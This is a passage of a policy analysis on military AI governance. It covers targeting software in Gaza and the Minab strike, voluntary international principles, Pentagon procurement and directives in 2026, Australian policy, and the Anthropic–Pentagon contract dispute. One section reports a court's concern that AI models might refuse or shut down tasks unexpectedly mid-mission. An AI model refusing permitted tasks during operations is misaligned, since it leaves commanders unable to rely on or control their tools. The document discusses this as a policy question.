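| Main evidence | Anonymous officers, against an official denial | How the technology works, and one named developer | Anonymous officials, satellite images and the UN mission |

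A person chose or approved the target in all three cases, so each had a human in the loop. The Ukrainian operator leaves the most to the weapon but may well know the most about the target, having watched it until moments before impact. The officers in Gaza and at Central Command ordered strikes with ordinary bombs and missiles, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the lists they worked from or the checks they skipped.

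A different rule might have helped, one requiring anyone who approves a planned strike to look first at recent evidence that the program did not supply. It would probably have saved the school. In Gaza, the army could have targeted only as many junior suspects as its analysts could investigate. The commander of Unit 8200 complained about this "human bottleneck" in a 2021 book and proposed software to remove it.

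## Whether voluntary principles change what armed forces do

No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school in Minab, and no rule required one to. Voluntary principles on military AI aren't binding either, so they affect an attack only if somebody turns them into an order, a test, a contract term or a law, and then checks that people follow it.

### What endorsement commits a government to

The US State Department listed 58 governments as endorsing the Political Declaration in late 2024. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed REAIM's Call to Action in 2023. A similar number endorsed the Blueprint for Action a year later, but China did not. Support had fallen sharply by the A Coruña summit in February 2026, where Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the Pathways to Action and that the United States and China did not.

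The more specific demands in the A Coruña text may have put off some governments, but the change of administration in Washington probably explains more of the American decision.

Endorsement creates no legal duty. Governments that endorse the Political Declaration promise to implement its measures and to publish appropriate information about how they do so, but they decide which information is appropriate. None of the four texts provides for inspections.

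Some evidence suggests that the summits had an effect. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarizes five regional consultations that UNIDIR facilitated in 2025. Governments reported progress since 2024, including new defense AI strategies and better practices in procurement and legal review, and Afina partly credits the regular meetings. However, the governments were describing their own progress, and two of the summit hosts, Spain and South Korea, funded the study. Many armed forces were also buying AI by then and might have written strategies without the summits.

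### How a principle becomes an instruction

One of the Pentagon's 2020 principles is that AI should be "traceable", but that word alone gives a programmer very little guidance. The department's software instruction of September 2026 is much more specific. According to MeriTalk, teams that use AI to write software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. For proprietary software, the supplier of an approved AI service must also guarantee by contract that it won't use government data to train outside models, and must let officials audit the service. An auditor can check whether the required records exist.

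That instruction covers programming rather than attacks, but a ministry could treat targeting in the same way. It has several means of doing so.

| Means | What it can add to a principle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Named duties and required approvals | The ministry can rewrite it or grant waivers |
| Contract | Results that a supplier must prove, such as an error rate | The terms are often secret, and the buyer can accept less |
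| Testing | Evidence of how and when a system fails | Results go out of date when the software changes |
| Training | People who know a system's limits | It takes time, and habits can slip under pressure |
| Legislation | Duties that the ministry cannot drop by itself | Legislators are slow and often use vague terms |
| Outside check | Facts that the armed force did not choose to publish | Auditors and journalists depend on access |

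These means work best together. The Pentagon's principles were already years old when Congress's auditors found gaps in its plans for monitoring AI.

### Faster procurement

A ministry has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want procurement officials to include the principles in their requirements before they invite bids, and to publish the error rates, confidence thresholds and documentation they expect. For example, requiring a targeting program to display the age of every record and block approval of old records until somebody rechecks them would help define "appropriate" human judgment in practice.

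Governments are also trying to buy much faster. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011, whereas Palantir and Anduril told British legislators that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Some of the traditional delay is waste, but officials use some of it to check safety and legality. Traditional testing is also designed for a finished product. If a supplier keeps updating its software over the cloud, the version in use may differ from the one that testers approved.

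Goussac and Boulanin look at how three governments have handled this:

- **Ukraine** lets combat units buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly need a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the reviews are public. The government has said that it does not intend to regulate AI in the defense sector.
- **The United States** set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, through a purchasing route that avoids the usual federal rules. The Pentagon said that Directive 3000.09 and its AI principles still applied, but has not explained publicly how officials would fit the reviews into the shorter schedule.
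- **The United Kingdom** now limits equipment programs to five years and digital ones to three, and prefers to field a basic version early and improve it. Its procurement model adds expert challenge at the start of a program but does not explain how its commitments on responsible AI apply.

This shows that outsiders can't tell whether faster buying has made any system less safe, even in countries that publish a good deal. Goussac and Boulanin think that buying in stages could help, because each new version gives officials another chance to check the system. That is true if officials have the time and authority to reject a version that soldiers are already using.

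American policy on counter-drone weapons puts more pressure on those officials. Under a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, they are to give interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and finish the longer-term paperwork later. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Delay endangers a base under drone attack, but officials may give it too much weight because its harm is easier to see than the harm from a fault that nobody has found yet. The memorandum does not change the rules on using these weapons.

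Hegseth wants to go further and combine buying with fighting. Two days later he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs together, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command would not exist for about a year, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders issued near-term deadlines on November 30. Engineers who work beside operators should hear about faults sooner. The risk is that the people who want a weapon quickly will also decide whether it is ready.

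### Australia's policy without an operating standard

Australia's defense AI policy of March 2026 requires that AI be lawful, follow the department's values-based principles and have controls in proportion to the risk. The Cove calls it "the right policy" but criticizes it for lacking a working standard. A commander with ninety seconds to decide can agree with all three requirements and still not know whether to insist on a second source.

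The article suggests that the department publish a matrix that sorts cases by five stages of targeting, three speeds of operation and three roles for the AI. Each of the 45 cells would have its own procedure. For instance, the procedure for a planned strike that software recommended might require a recent image from another source. The article does not supply these procedures, and writing them would be most of the work.

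It also raises the question of whether there should be a new legal review when a supplier retrains or replaces the model. This matters, as it does in testing, because lawyers who reviewed a program when the army bought it may never have seen the version now in use.

It would be unfair to call the Australian policy a failure yet, because the department is still reviewing its targeting doctrine and some procedures may be classified. The UK took two years to follow its 2022 principles with a detailed directive. But if Australian troops deploy before the doctrine is ready, they will have to improvise or use an ally's standard.

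### American policy in 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. The targeting doctrine that followed in April warns that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg News. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't include any.

In June, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 that was due in early September. No revised version appears to be public, so outsiders still have only the 2023 text. Michael Horowitz, who worked on that text, told NOTUS that he was not very worried because the military wants reliable weapons. His argument is more reassuring about malfunctions than about strikes like the one on Minab, where the missiles hit the building that the planners had chosen.

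Congress could write part of the policy into law, and the Pentagon could then no longer remove it by itself. In June the Senate's version of the annual defense bill contained a ban on using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though NOTUS reported at the time that the bill had not reached the Senate floor. The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, but the clause could cover more than the directive does, because software that helps a headquarters plan attacks need not be part of a weapon.

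The bill doesn't explain what the phrase means, so a court or committee would face the same uncertainty as readers of the directive. Its reporting duties may be more useful, as they would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing. Senator Mike Rounds warned that any AI policy may be outdated within six months. That is a good argument against putting technical standards in a statute, but a duty to report incidents would stay useful much longer.

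### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to set limits by contract. The Pentagon began using Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic says in a court petition, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

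Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, and Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who could rule out these uses.

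In early March 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The administration also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In court, the Justice Department described a narrower ban that let contractors use Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

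Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts ruled differently. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic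 as supply chain risk*.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree. For now, the second designation stands, and the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

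OpenAI, a competitor, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. Its published terms allow all lawful purposes but bar the department from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless of department policy, whereas OpenAI's depends partly on rules that the Pentagon can rewrite. Since Directive 3000.09 has no general requirement for a human in the loop, OpenAI's clause may forbid very little. OpenAI also said that it would supply its models only through the cloud and run its own safety software. The cloud requirement could restrict the models' use more than the clause does, because a weapon that has lost its data link can't reach them.

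### Whether suppliers should set limits

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they often know most about how their products fail. A company that thinks its model will misidentify people has good reason not to sell it for choosing whom to kill. A contract is also easier to enforce than a principle. If the buyer has no plans for a prohibited use, the limit should make little difference to it.

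Opponents reply that voters can remove a government that makes bad military decisions but have no such power over a company. Commanders answer for an attack, so they need tools they can rely on and control. A general limit also needs interpretation. For example, Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare might or might not cover software in a ship's missile defense, which fires by itself but at unmanned targets. If the captain and the supplier read the contract differently, it would be dangerous to discover this during an attack. Amodei's distinction between areas of use and operational decisions helps only partly, because somebody still has to decide which area an operation falls into.

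The appeals court's worry about sudden shutdowns applies most strongly to software that can refuse a task during a mission. It applies much less to a limit both sides know in advance, since the military can plan around the limit or buy from someone else. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The courts therefore had to decide whether the government could blacklist the company, and their rulings don't settle whether suppliers should set limits.

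Supplier limits are a poor substitute for public rules, because a military can switch to a company with looser terms and a company can loosen its own when it needs the revenue. Anthropic's limits also did not restrict most targeting work. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had been used in the Minab strike, but that such a use would not have broken the company's limits.

### Whether principles prepare binding rules or replace them

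Supporters of voluntary principles argue that governments accept a rule more easily once they have used its language for a while. American policy is a fairly good example. The Pentagon adopted its AI principles in 2020, Directive 3000.09 made them binding on its weapons programs in 2023, and the Senate bill would put the directive's standard into law. In Geneva, the GGE moved from general principles in 2019 to agreed elements in 2026 and a mandate to develop an instrument.

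Critics fear that voluntary principles let a government look responsible without accepting any limit, and so ease the pressure on it to join a treaty. The United States promoted the Political Declaration, and in November 2026 it opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. But it had argued for relying on existing law well before the declaration, so the declaration probably did not cause its opposition.

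Most governments at the November conference still wanted binding rules, which suggests that the spread of voluntary principles has not reduced demand for a treaty. Afina reports that many at UNIDIR's consultations also preferred the United Nations to outside initiatives such as REAIM for talks between states. The critics' argument that principles are replacing a treaty is stronger for decision support. The treaty talks concern autonomous weapons, so for software that only recommends targets, voluntary principles are nearly all that governments have agreed on internationally beyond the existing law of war.

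Voluntary principles have done more to spread shared wording than to persuade reluctant military powers to accept new limits. That wording helps people draft laws, but it can also make those laws vague. For example, the Senate could pass its clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leave the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate, much as it does now.
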